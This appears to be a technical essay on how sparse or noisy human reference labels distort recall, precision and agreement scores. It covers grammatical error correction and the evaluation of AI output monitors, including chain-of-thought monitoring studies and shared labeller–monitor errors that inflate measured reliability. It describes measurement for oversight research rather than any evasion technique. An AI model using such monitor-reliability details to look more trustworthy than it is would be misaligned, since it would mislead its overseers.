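The Cambridge system's score nearly doubled without any change to its output. The human score also rose, but reached only 72.6 even with nine annotators in the reference. Bryant and Ng treat this figure as a ceiling, because software can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. They propose ratio scoring, which divides the system's score by the human score. By this measure, the Cambridge system performed about 74% as well as a person.

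A ratio makes a low score easier to interpret, but it does not remove the effect of having few references, because a shortage of references does not lower every score by the same factor. As references are added, the ratio rises from 61% to 74% for Cambridge and from 53% to 68% for AMU, so a ratio based on two annotators is not comparable with one based on nine.

The human ceiling also depends on the kind of error. When the reference included corrections from nine annotators, people scored just under 90 on noun number and on subject-verb agreement, where the fix is usually to add or remove an "s". They scored much lower on word choice, word order and conjunctions, where an error can be corrected in many ways.

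### Coverage

The human score rose by 10.8 points with the second annotator and by only 1.0 with the ninth. *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) shows that scores can level off long before annotators have found nearly all the valid corrections, so the small gain from the ninth annotator doesn't establish that these nine had found them.

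They start from the set of all valid corrections of a sentence x. Some are more popular than others, so each valid correction y has a probability, D(y), that an annotator would write it. Evaluators collect a reference set Y by asking several annotators. The coverage of Y is the probability that one more correction, drawn from the same distribution, is already in Y:

coverage = P(y ∈ Y), with y drawn from D

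Coverage is the probability that an annotator's correction is in the reference set. If one correction accounts for 40% of what annotators write, a reference set containing only that correction has 40% coverage, even if hundreds of others are valid.

Suppose evaluators measure accuracy as the share of corrected sentences that exactly match a reference. Let C(x) be the system's output for sentence x. If every reference is valid, an output can match one only if the output is valid too, so

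measured accuracy = P(C(x) ∈ Y) = P(C(x) is valid) × P(C(x) ∈ Y, given that C(x) is valid)

The first factor is the system's true accuracy. The second equals coverage under one further assumption: when the system produces a valid correction, it chooses among the valid options with the same probabilities as the annotators. Then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × coverage

If a system corrects 60% of sentences validly and is scored against references with 40% coverage, its measured accuracy is 24%. The 36-point gap is the low coverage bias, which equals true accuracy × (1 − coverage). Testing more sentences makes the measurement more precise, but only better coverage reduces the bias.

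The formula applies to a single sentence. Using it on averages over a test set also requires that the system does no better on sentences with high coverage than on others. Suppose half the sentences are easy, with 90% true accuracy and 80% coverage, and half are hard, with 50% true accuracy and 20% coverage. Multiplying the average accuracy (70%) by the average coverage (50%) predicts a score of 35%, but the measured score would be 41%. Easy errors probably have fewer valid corrections, so dividing a measured score by average coverage is likely to overstate true accuracy.

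### How many valid corrections there are

To estimate coverage, Choshen and Abend took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the same student essays and paid online workers to write 50 corrections for each. They told the workers to change only what was necessary and not to improve the style. For one sentence, "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease", the 50 workers wrote 44 different versions.

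Fifty responses cannot include every rare correction, so the researchers inferred the rest of the distribution with a statistical method developed to estimate how many variants of a gene remain undiscovered.

| Corrections that an annotator would write with probability of at least | Average number per sentence | Share of all annotators' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1% | 8.7 | 58% |
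| 0.1% | 74 | 75% |
| any | 1,351 | 100% |

A few popular corrections account for over half of what people write, and more than a thousand rare ones make up much of the rest. The first few references include the popular corrections, and each later one is likely to add a rare one. This is why scores level off while coverage is still low.

The total of 1,351 is an extrapolation, and some of the rare corrections are probably mistakes. For example, one worker wrote that relatives "may have be prone" to the disease. The researchers had three annotators judge whether the collected corrections were valid, and even the rarest passed 78% of the time. Reducing the total by 22% would still leave more than 1,000.

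The range is even wider when the task allows more freedom. In text simplification, where people reword a sentence to make it easier to read, the researchers estimated 2,636 versions per sentence. Versions with a probability of at least 1% made up 14% of what people wrote, compared with 58% for grammar correction. Rewriting a confusing paragraph, as an AI reviewer might do, is probably closer to simplification than to grammar correction.

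Choshen and Abend then calculated the scores of a perfect system, one that draws each output at random from the corrections people would write. Its F0.5 was 42 out of 100 against two references, the usual number at the time. Even with 20 references, its measured accuracy was only about 50%, and each further reference added about 0.4 percentage points.

In a test of detection alone, an output matched a reference if it changed the same words, whatever it changed them to. The perfect system still scored only 54% with ten references, so a monitor that only flags problems can also lose credit for valid answers. However, a single difference in which words were changed was enough to fail the whole sentence, so the test probably understates how often annotators find the same individual error.

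### Why one correction factor does not suit every system

Ratio scoring assumes that having too few references lowers every system's score by roughly the same proportion. Choshen and Abend object that the loss depends on which corrections a system makes. For example, a sentence might have 61 valid corrections: a popular one that 40% of annotators would write, and 60 rare ones that 1% each would write. Evaluators collect two references for this sentence.

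- A system that always gives the popular correction matches a reference with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%.
- A system that chooses as annotators do matches with probability 27%, which is the average coverage of two references.
- A system that always gives the same rare correction matches with probability 1 − 0.99², or 2%.

All three systems are perfect, but dividing their scores by the human score of 27% would give ratios of 239%, 100% and 7%. The same problem arises if a system corrects only the kinds of error that have few valid repairs, such as noun number, and does not correct word choice.

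Choshen and Abend report that two real systems outscored their perfect system when all three were measured against two references. They conclude that dividing by human performance cannot remove the bias. But their perfect system scored 42, whereas Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 56.7 against two colleagues on the full essays. The online workers may have agreed less with each other than Bryant and Ng's annotators did, and the perfect system's corrections came only from short sentences. So it is uncertain whether the two real systems beat careful human correctors. The argument is more secure than this comparison, because the example with three perfect systems does not depend on those scores.

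For the same reason, evaluators of an AI output monitor should not divide measured recall by the agreement between annotators and call the result true recall. This would give too much credit to a monitor that finds the obvious problems and too little to one that finds unusual but valid problems.

### When leaving an error alone pays

Low coverage can also change how developers build their systems. Choshen and Abend consider a system that suspects a phrase is wrong and must either correct it or leave it. Let p<sub>detect</sub> be the probability that the phrase really is wrong and p<sub>correct</sub> the probability that the system can repair it validly. If the system makes a change, it gets credit only if the repair is valid and also appears in the references. If it leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit when the phrase was fine after all. Leaving the phrase alone therefore gives the better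 expected score when

p<sub>correct</sub> × p<sub>coverage</sub> < 1 − p<sub>detect</sub>

Suppose the phrase has an 80% chance of being wrong, the system's correction has a 60% chance of being valid, and coverage is 30%. Correcting the phrase earns credit with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, while leaving it alone earns credit with probability 20%. The system therefore scores better by leaving the phrase alone, even though a correction is three times as likely to be right. With full coverage, correcting would score better because it would earn credit with probability 60%.

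Measures that favour precision also penalize a change that matches no reference. If the penalty is α times the reward for a match, the condition becomes

p<sub>correct</sub> × p<sub>coverage</sub> − α × (1 − p<sub>correct</sub> × p<sub>coverage</sub>) < 1 − p<sub>detect</sub>

In the same example, coverage must exceed 33% for correction to be worthwhile when there is no penalty, and 78% when α = 0.5.

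Systems of the time did correct too little. In the student essays, a human annotator changed exactly six words in 36 sentences, while no system did so in more than five sentences. The shortfall was smallest for errors with few possible repairs. Systems made 96% as many noun-number corrections as the annotators, 67% as many determiner corrections ("a", "the") and 15% as many changes of verb. This pattern fits the incentive, but scoring may not have caused it, since choosing a better verb is also harder than adding an "s".

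A second experiment tested the incentive more directly. The researchers took 100 candidate corrections per sentence from one system and selected the highest-scoring one. When they scored the candidates against more references, the selected corrections changed more words. A developer who tunes a system against few references would be making a similar selection and would tend to end up with a more cautious system.

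Language models tend to do the opposite. When simply told to fix errors, they also rewrite correct passages, which lowers precision, and developers now try to restrain them. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) told seven models to make only minimal edits. Recall fell by 6 to 22 points, but F0.5 rose for six models and barely changed for the seventh. For Qwen3-8B, recall fell from 46.9% to 27.6%, while F0.5 rose from 45.6 to 46.7. With β = 1, its F-score would have fallen from 46 to 37.

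Karpo and Chernodub also had an AI agent improve the prompts step by step. The agent kept a change only if it raised F0.5, and for the three commercial models it rejected most of the changes meant to raise recall. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe got a similar result in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) by sampling eight corrections of each sentence from the same model and keeping only the edits that recurred. On a standard English test, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's F0.5 from 54.0 to 63.1 but lowered its recall from 61.6% to 51.5%.

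Much of this restraint is deliberate. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that standard tests favour precision because a wrong change is considered worse than an ignored error. A student also learns little from a page of unnecessary rewriting. But these methods probably discard some valid corrections that no annotator wrote. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), Labib, Wang and colleagues had 1,730 of GPT-4o's departures from the references judged individually, and 74% were rated at least as good as the reference. Tuning an AI monitor for F0.5 against a sparse reference set should likewise push it towards raising fewer flags.

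### Comparing corrections place by place

Scoring each sentence against its best-matching reference also makes no use of some of the reference corrections. A system may repair one error as the first annotator did and another as the second did. Both repairs are in the references, but the whole sentence matches neither annotator's version. *CLEME* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a scoring method that compares the versions piece by piece.

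CLEME lists the edits that turn the original sentence into the system's version and into each reference. It then merges overlapping edits into chunks and splits every version at the same boundaries. For example, one student wrote "the technologies were", which one annotator changed to "technologies have" and another to "technology has". ERRANT counts two edits in the first correction and three in the second, so equally good answers get different amounts of credit. CLEME treats the whole phrase as one chunk in both corrections.

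After this alignment, evaluators can still choose the best reference for each sentence, which Ye and colleagues call dependent scoring, or they can use independent scoring, which accepts a chunk if it matches the same chunk in any reference. In one example, a system changed "ways can" to "ways that can", as the first annotator did, and "or" to "and", as the second did. Independent scoring accepts both changes but dependent scoring accepts only one.

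The choice greatly changes the Cambridge system's recall. The table shows chunk counts for the 2014 test, which has two references per sentence. The recall figures give slightly more weight to longer chunks.

| | Dependent scoring | Independent scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 588 | 596 |
| Rejected changes | 1,303 | 1,295 |
| Missed errors | 1,132 | 778 |
| Chunks rightly left alone | 6,347 | 6,701 |
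| Recall | 32.8% | 41.1% |

Combining repairs from different annotators explains very little of the gain, since only eight more changes became acceptable. The number of missed errors fell by 354, and the number of chunks rightly left alone rose by the same amount. These must be places where the system changed nothing and only one of the two annotators made a correction. Independent scoring counts the unchanged text as a match with the annotator who made no correction.

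In effect, a system that leaves a chunk alone has missed an error only if every annotator corrected that chunk. In the example at the start of this section, this rule would require a monitor to find only b, the one problem that both annotators marked. Each new annotator can remove errors from the required list but cannot add any. This is reasonable if an annotator who leaves a phrase alone has decided that it is acceptable. But if they overlooked an error, independent scoring does not count it as a miss when the system overlooks it too.

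Scoring under the independence assumption can also accept combinations of changes that make no sense. A student wrote "If not their family then who else". One annotator rewrote this as "If family do not help then who else", which required changes before and after "not". A system that made only the first change would produce "If family do not their family then who else", and independent scoring would accept that change because it matches a reference.

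Ye and colleagues asked three people to judge pairs of chunks from 1,000 sentences, and each person considered 91% to 94% of the pairs independent. Agreement between them was modest (kappa of 0.39 to 0.43). Dependent pairs may still be common in heavily corrected sentences. A sentence with five corrected chunks has ten pairs, so at these rates it would contain 0.6 to 0.9 dependent pairs on average. The researchers describe independent scoring as an upper bound on performance and dependent scoring as a lower bound. These bounds apply only to the collected references, because both methods reject a valid correction that no annotator wrote.

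When calculating recall, CLEME also does not count a failed repair as a missed error. If a system faces ten errors, repairs four correctly, repairs three wrongly and ignores three, its recall is 4/10, or 40%, under ERRANT and 4/7, or 57%, under CLEME. The system noticed 70% of the errors, which neither figure shows. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) notes that a later version, *CLEME2.0* (2024), separates correct repairs, wrong repairs, missed errors and unnecessary changes. Evaluators of a monitor that both flags and corrects need a similar breakdown, because a correct flag with a bad fix may still help the user.

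Second, a system gets credit for a chunk only if all of it is right. One system corrected the misspelled "firghtenning" but received no credit because the same chunk contained other, unfixed errors. This is more likely with more annotators, since their overlapping edits merge into longer chunks. The average corrected chunk has 1.3 words with two references and 2.4 words with the ten from Bryant and Ng.

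The alignment also better shows how well several annotators cover the locations of errors. Ye and colleagues held out each of the ten annotators in turn and found that the other nine had made changes in the same places for 91% of the held-out annotator's edits. With only one other annotator, on the 2014 references, the figure was 51%. This test is lenient, because a long chunk can contain two unrelated edits. Still, 91% is far above the 54% that Choshen and Abend found when every changed word in a sentence had to agree. Nine or ten annotators may therefore be enough to locate most of the errors that another annotator would mark, even though they supply only a fraction of the valid corrections.

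Ye and colleagues tested CLEME by comparing its ranking of 13 sets of output with human rankings. On the 2014 references, its correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for ERRANT. Choshen and Abend warn that such comparisons cannot reveal a bias towards caution if all the systems are similarly cautious. When Ye and colleagues averaged CLEME's dependent scores over sentences, the original, uncorrected essays scored 31.3, close to the Cambridge system's 32.9 and well above another system's 23.3. Because these essays contained no corrections, their whole score came from sentences where CLEME gives credit for changing nothing.

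## When annotators disagree on whether there is a problem

When one annotator marks a problem and another leaves the same text alone, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may disagree about what counts as a problem. Evaluators should remove mistakes from the reference set, but removing differences of opinion hides that the monitor serves some people better than others.

### Slips, opinions and disagreements in name only

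In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people annotate each of almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. The annotators first said whether a comment might be toxic. If they saw a toxic implication, they described it by answering fixed questions, such as whom it was about. They agreed only moderately on whether comments were toxic, with an average kappa of 0.42.

To find out why the descriptions differed, the annotators reviewed 47 English comments in which all three had seen a toxic implication, this time with each other's answers visible. Some disagreements turned out to be errors. Others were only apparent, because the answers differed but were all correct. In a third group, the annotators had read the comment differently but accepted each other's reading as valid. They could not explain the rest, usually because one annotator rejected another's interpretation outright.

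The table shows the number of comments for four of the questions, calculated from the published percentages. A disagreement with two causes appears in the lower of the two rows.

| | Whom the claim is about | Positive or negative | Kind of claim | Past, present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 32 | 26 | 18 | 16 |
| Error | 3 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| In name only | 5 | 1 | 11 | 18 |
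| Difference in judgment | 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Unexplained | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Of the 96 disagreements in the table, 35 were only apparent, 25 were differences in judgment and 20 were errors. In one apparent disagreement, over a comment about the earthquakes in Turkey, one annotator recorded a claim that Muslim Turks had come to harm, while the others recorded a claim that President Erdoğan or his government had behaved badly. The comment contained both claims. If an AI system had written the comment, the reference set should list both, because a monitor could catch either one and miss the other.

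These proportions may not apply to disagreements about whether there is a problem, because the team examined only comments where the annotators agreed on that. The annotators were also judging their own disagreements, and seeing a colleague's answer may have made them more willing to call it correct. Still, asking annotators to explain a disagreement helps evaluators decide whether to correct a label, add another or keep both as opinions.

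Evaluators can also give the annotators more information and ask again. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes disagreement that shrinks when annotators have more context, expertise or time from disagreement that remains. An annotator who accepted the wrong date in the library answer would probably change their mind after rereading the notice, but one who objected to "a lovely place to take children" might not. The test is imperfect because people's opinions also change over time.

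### When the labels contain errors

Suppose every item either has a problem or is clean, and any wrong label is an annotator's mistake. Let π be the prevalence, the share of items that have a problem. The monitor's sensitivity, Se<sub>M</sub>, is its true recall, and its specificity, Sp<sub>M</sub>, is the share of clean items it does not flag. Se<sub>L</sub> and Sp<sub>L</sub> are the annotator's sensitivity and specificity.

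The labeller correctly marks a share π × Se<sub>L</sub> of all items as faulty and wrongly marks a share (1 − π) × (1 − Sp<sub>L</sub>). Assume that the monitor and the labeller err independently: among faulty items, the monitor is no more likely to miss those the labeller missed, and among clean items, it is no more likely to flag those the labeller wrongly marked. The monitor then flags a share Se<sub>M</sub> of the correctly labelled items and a share 1 − Sp<sub>M</sub> of the wrongly labelled ones, so

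measured recall = [π × Se<sub>L</sub> × Se<sub>M</sub> + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp<sub>L</sub>) × (1 − Sp<sub>M</sub>)] / [π × Se<sub>L</sub> + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp<sub>L</sub>)]

The effect is large when problems are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 items have a problem, and a monitor and a labeller each have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Faulty items | Clean items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
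| Labelled as faulty | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Labelled as faulty and flagged by the monitor | 810 | 10 | 820 |

The monitor catches 90% of the faulty items, but its measured recall is 820/1,890, or 43%. More than half of the items labelled faulty are not faulty, and the test counts a miss each time the monitor correctly ignores one of them.

A shorter version of the formula uses q, the share of "faulty" labels that are correct:

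measured recall = q × Se<sub>M</sub> + (1 − q) × (1 − Sp<sub>M</sub>)

With the same monitor and labeller, q and measured recall depend on the prevalence:

| Prevalence | Correct share of "faulty" labels (q) | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 43.4% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 8.4% |

Occasional labelling mistakes therefore have little effect on a benchmark in which half the items are faulty, such as AutoMonitor-Bench, but they can badly distort a test on ordinary traffic. Evaluators can estimate q by having experts recheck a random sample of the "faulty" labels and then solve the formula for Se<sub>M</sub>.

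More labellers also help if their mistakes are independent. With three such labellers and 1% prevalence, a majority vote raises measured recall to 87%, because two people rarely mislabel the same clean item. Taking the union of their labels lowers it to 24%, because every clean item that any of them mislabels enters the reference set.

### Errors that the monitor and the labeller share

A monitor and a labeller often make the same mistakes. Both might flag a response as abusive when it quotes a slur in order to condemn it, or overlook the same obscure error. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, mention a project in which annotators labelling names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify ones.

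Mistakes shared by the monitor and the labeller raise measured recall. In the example with 1% prevalence, each wrongly marks 990 clean items as faulty. If their errors are independent, only about ten of these items overlap. If half overlap, measured recall rises from 43% to (810 + 495)/1,890, or 69%. If all overlap, it is 95%. If the monitor and the labeller also miss the same 100 faulty items, measured recall and measured precision are both 100%, even though the monitor's true recall is still 90% and more than half of its flags are false alarms.

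In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in AI systems that turn a question into a database query. The system writes 50 candidate queries, runs them and groups those that return the same result. Its confidence score is the share of queries in the largest group. Testers then judge the chosen query by checking whether it returns the same result as a reference query, often on the same database. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence, which can make the system look more confident and a wrong answer look correct.

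The researchers compared a benchmark's single database with a stricter suite of several databases. They evaluated confidence scores by ROC AUC, which measures how often a score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In all 16 combinations of four scores and four models, a score had a higher ROC AUC when the database or suite that formed its groups also supplied its labels. Scores based on the probability the model gave to its own output, which used neither the database nor the suite, did not show this advantage.

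Two experts then judged answers from two of the models without seeing either set of labels. For one model, forming the groups with the suite seemed to raise the ROC AUC by 8.3 percentage points when the suite also supplied the labels, but by only 1.5 points (interval −1.2 to 4.3) under the experts' labels. For the other model, the gain was about nine points under the suite's labels and 7.0 under the experts'. The size of the inflation is therefore hard to predict without independent labels. Evaluators run the same risk when they test an AI monitor on labels written by the same or a similar model.

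### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote worked well for the three labellers above because every dissenting vote was a mistake, but it also discards dissent that is a matter of opinion. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, warn that majority voting can silence underrepresented groups. They also acknowledge that some disagreement comes from careless annotation, which is hard to tell apart from a difference of opinion.

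A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study of 24,000 tweets in which 5% were labeled hate speech by most annotators, but only 1.3% by all of them.

Suppose ten annotators judge a set of AI responses. Three of the annotators come from a community that some of the responses insult in ways the other seven do not recognise.

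| Who calls the response harmful | Responses | Caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All ten annotators | 10 | 9 |
| The three and three others | 20 | 12 |
| Only the three | 40 | 8 |

The monitor's recall is 70% (21/30) against the majority labels. Against each annotator's own labels, it is 90% (9/10) for four annotators, 70% for another three, and 41% (29/70) for the three from the insulted community. Reporting recall by group would show evaluators that the monitor misses most of what this community finds harmful.

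Evaluators can also pool everyone's labels, which weights each response by its share of the votes. If s<sub>i</sub> is the share of annotators who consider response i harmful, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if not, then

vote-weighted recall = Σ s<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub> / Σ s<sub>i</sub>

In the example, vote-weighted recall is 18.6/34, or 55%. This measure includes flags raised by only a minority of labellers, but it also includes mistaken flags. When problems are rare and each labeller occasionally flags a clean item, vote-weighted recall is as misleading as the 43% in the earlier example.

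Reporting by group requires personal information about annotators, which Villate-Castillo's team notes is often sensitive or unavailable. People with the same background can also disagree. A small panel may not include anyone from the minority. If 30% of people would object to a response, a random panel of three has a 34% chance (0.7³) of including no one who objects. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 annotators per item. With 12, that chance falls to about 1%.

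### Keeping opinions and removing slips

Gordon and colleagues developed a way to count annotators' lasting opinions while excluding slips. They define an annotator's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. The probability that any one answer differs from the primary label is p<sub>flip</sub>.

Researchers can measure p<sub>flip</sub> directly in datasets where annotators answered the same question more than once. For example, an annotator who departs from their primary label 10% of the time will give two different answers to a repeated yes-or-no question 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). For other datasets, the team estimates p<sub>flip</sub> from patterns in the table of annotations. It then removes the estimated slips and compares each of the classifier's decisions with every annotator's primary label instead of one majority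 label.

On a popular test of toxic comment detection, the adjustment lowered the ROC AUC from the 0.95 reported for leading classifiers to 0.73. Even a classifier that reproduced every majority label would reach only 0.73, because many annotators disagree with the majority. The adjustment made little difference in tasks such as recognising objects, where people mostly agree.

Recall behaves similarly. In the example with ten annotators, a monitor that flagged exactly the 30 majority-labelled responses would have perfect recall against the majority labels but a vote-weighted recall of only 22/34, or 65%. It could raise its vote-weighted recall by also flagging the 40 responses that only three annotators considered harmful, but the other seven would consider each of those flags a false alarm.

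The toxicity result dates from 2021, but better classifiers would not remove this ceiling, because it comes from disagreement among people. The ceiling does depend on what annotators judge, and a detailed policy might leave them less room to disagree. The method also measures how many people would agree with a decision, which is not always what evaluators need to know. If an annotator consistently misunderstands the instructions, the method keeps the misunderstanding as their primary label. Evidence can settle some questions, such as whether a date contradicts a source, so evaluators should correct mistaken labels on those questions and use this method for problems that depend on opinion.

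### Estimating each annotator's errors

When an item does have one right answer, evaluators can do better than giving every annotator an equal vote. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. The paper applies the method to patient records, where several doctors might record different answers for the same patient.

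The model assumes that each item belongs to exactly one true category, such as "faulty" or "clean". Each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each label to items in each category. Given the true category, annotators err independently. The estimation, which software such as Toloka's *DawidSkene* carries out, works as follows:

1. Start with a rough probability that each item is faulty, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
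2. Use these probabilities to estimate the prevalence and each annotator's error rates. For example, an annotator's sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities for the items they flagged, divided by the sum for all the items they judged.
3. Use the new error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

An example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows why the third step can overrule a majority. Suppose 20% of items are faulty and three annotators judge one item.

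| Annotator | Share of faulty items flagged | Share of clean items flagged | Verdict on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | faulty |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | faulty |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | clean |

Multiplying the prevalence by the probability of each verdict gives a weight for each category:

faulty: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

clean: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item is faulty is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three annotators flagged it. Those two flag many clean items, so their flags are weak evidence of a fault. The third rarely misses a fault, so a "clean" verdict from that annotator is strong evidence that the item is clean.

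The method needs at least three annotators. With two who judge every item, there are five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates per person), but the four possible pairs of verdicts give only three independent frequencies. With three annotators, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. Evaluators can replace the vote shares in the vote-weighted formula with the resulting probabilities. They can also include the monitor as an extra annotator and have the model estimate its sensitivity. But if the monitor makes the same mistakes as some of the annotators, their agreement makes them all appear more reliable than they are.

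The model has a more basic problem when several answers are valid. Suppose half of all responses are harmful, and the model estimates that each of ten annotators is right 80% of the time. If six call a response harmful and four do not, the odds that it is harmful are (0.8/0.2)<sup>6−4</sup>, or 16 to 1. The model gives a 94% probability of harm, although four in ten people may sincerely disagree and would do so again. It also counts those four verdicts as probable errors. If a group regularly disagrees with the majority, the model therefore gives its members low accuracy estimates, which reduces their influence on every other item.

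Corrections cause the same problem, because the model treats two valid corrections of one sentence as mutually exclusive categories. If annotators have simply noticed different problems, evaluators can turn each suspected problem into a separate yes-or-no question, ask every annotator about it and run the model on the answers.

### Checking a monitor's verdicts against people

Researchers who use an AI monitor to label thousands of outputs often have people check a small sample. They usually report the percentage of cases in which the monitor and a person agree, along with Cohen's kappa. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

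κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how accurate the annotators are. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of items. If half the items are faulty, their kappa is 0.64. If 5% are faulty, it drops to 0.25, because the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 76%. Annotators can also have a high kappa without being accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would have a perfect kappa of 1.

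*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) provides a real example. In the study, AI models can inspect safety evidence before they decide whether to deploy a system. The models explain whether they chose to inspect it (stage 1) and what they did about the findings (stage 2), and an AI monitor sorts the explanations into categories. Two outside annotators labelled 90 explanations from each stage without seeing the monitor's labels or each other's.

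| Comparison | Stage 1 agreement | Stage 1 kappa | Stage 2 agreement | Stage 2 kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators A and B | 92.2% | 0.65 | 82.2% | 0.77 |
| Annotator A and monitor | 94.4% | 0.63 | 67.8% | 0.59 |
| Annotator B and monitor | 92.2% | 0.64 | 81.1% | 0.75 |

The two annotators agreed more often at stage 1, but their kappa was lower. Almost all stage 1 explanations fell into one category (weighing expected gains against losses), so the annotators would have agreed 78% of the time by chance. A monitor that put every explanation into that category would have agreed with them about 90% of the time but found none of the rarer kinds.

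At stage 2, the monitor agreed with annotator B about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other, but it agreed with annotator A much less often. If Tafveez had hired only one annotator, whether the monitor seemed as reliable as a human would have depended on which one he hired.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) had a single annotator judge 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The monitor reads an AI model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and judges whether an irrelevant detail in the prompt influenced the answer.

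| | Monitor: influence | Monitor: no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: influence | 30 | 4 |
| Annotator: no influence | 10 | 76 |

The monitor and the annotator agreed on 106 of the 120 cases (88.3%), with a kappa of 0.73. In most of the 14 disagreements, the model had considered the detail and then dismissed it, which the monitor tended to count as influence and the annotator did not. Without a second annotator, it is unclear whether the monitor was wrong or whether people would also disagree about these cases.

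Measured against the annotator, the monitor's recall in this sample is 30/34, or 88%. That figure depends on how the researchers chose the sample, which they did so that the monitor's verdict was "no influence" in exactly two-thirds of cases. The annotator confirmed 75% of the monitor's positive verdicts and found influence in 5% of the negative ones. If those percentages hold more widely, recall is 94% where the monitor gives a positive verdict in half of all cases and 63% where it does so in a tenth. The second figure is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on the rate of influence among negative verdicts, which is estimated from only four missed cases in 80. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%, which would put recall between about 81% and 41%.

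The sample also cannot be used to measure false alarms on clean cases, because the irrelevant detail had changed the model's behaviour in all 120 cases. A monitor that always answered "influence" would catch every case in the sample, however often that answer was wrong elsewhere. The ten cases in which only the monitor flagged influence do not measure these false alarms either, because the detail did have an effect in them and the disagreement is about what the written reasoning reveals. Duzan and Cooper Stickland therefore measured false alarms separately, using cases where the detail was absent or had not changed the model's behaviour.

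## Reference sets that leave out real problems

If no annotator notices a problem, the reference set will not contain it, no matter how evaluators combine the labels. These gaps can distort measured recall even when every label is correct.

### How missing labels change recall and precision

Coverage, c, is the share of valid problems that the reference set contains. Let r<sub>L</sub> be the monitor's recall on the labelled problems and r<sub>U</sub> its recall on the unlabelled ones. True recall is the average of the two, weighted by coverage:

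true recall = c × r<sub>L</sub> + (1 − c) × r<sub>U</sub>

If every label is valid, measured recall is r<sub>L</sub>. The error is therefore

measured recall − true recall = (1 − c) × (r<sub>L</sub> − r<sub>U</sub>)

Measured recall is too high when the monitor finds labelled problems more easily than unlabelled ones, and too low when it finds them less easily. If the labelled problems were a random sample of all problems, measured recall would be right on average, even if most problems were unlabelled.

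Suppose two monitors check a report with ten valid problems, of which annotators labelled four. Neither monitor raises a false alarm.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled problems found | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Unlabelled problems found | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Measured recall | 75% | 25% |
| True recall | 50% | 60% |
| Measured precision | 3/5, or 60% | 1/6, or 17% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

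Monitor B finds more problems, but its measured recall is a third of monitor A's. Both lose precision because each correct flag on an unlabelled problem counts as a false positive. In general,

measured precision = true precision × share of correct flags that hit a labelled problem

That share cannot exceed 100%, so missing labels can lower precision but never raise it.

Results like monitor A's are likely when some problems are obvious, because annotators and monitors both tend to notice those, while results like monitor B's are likely when the two look for different things. An evaluator who knows the coverage but not r<sub>U</sub> can say only that true recall lies between c × r<sub>L</sub> and c × r<sub>L</sub> + (1 − c). With 40% coverage, this range is 30% to 90% for monitor A and 10% to 70% for monitor B. Narrowing these ranges requires an estimate of how many problems nobody labelled.

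Human code reviews can miss most of the valid issues. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) extracted 391 issues from the original human reviews of 200 pull requests from 50 popular code repositories. They then had six AI models review the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the models' comments. This added 1,114 issues. The human reviews therefore contained at most 26% of the valid issues (391 of 1,505), since the models may have missed some too.

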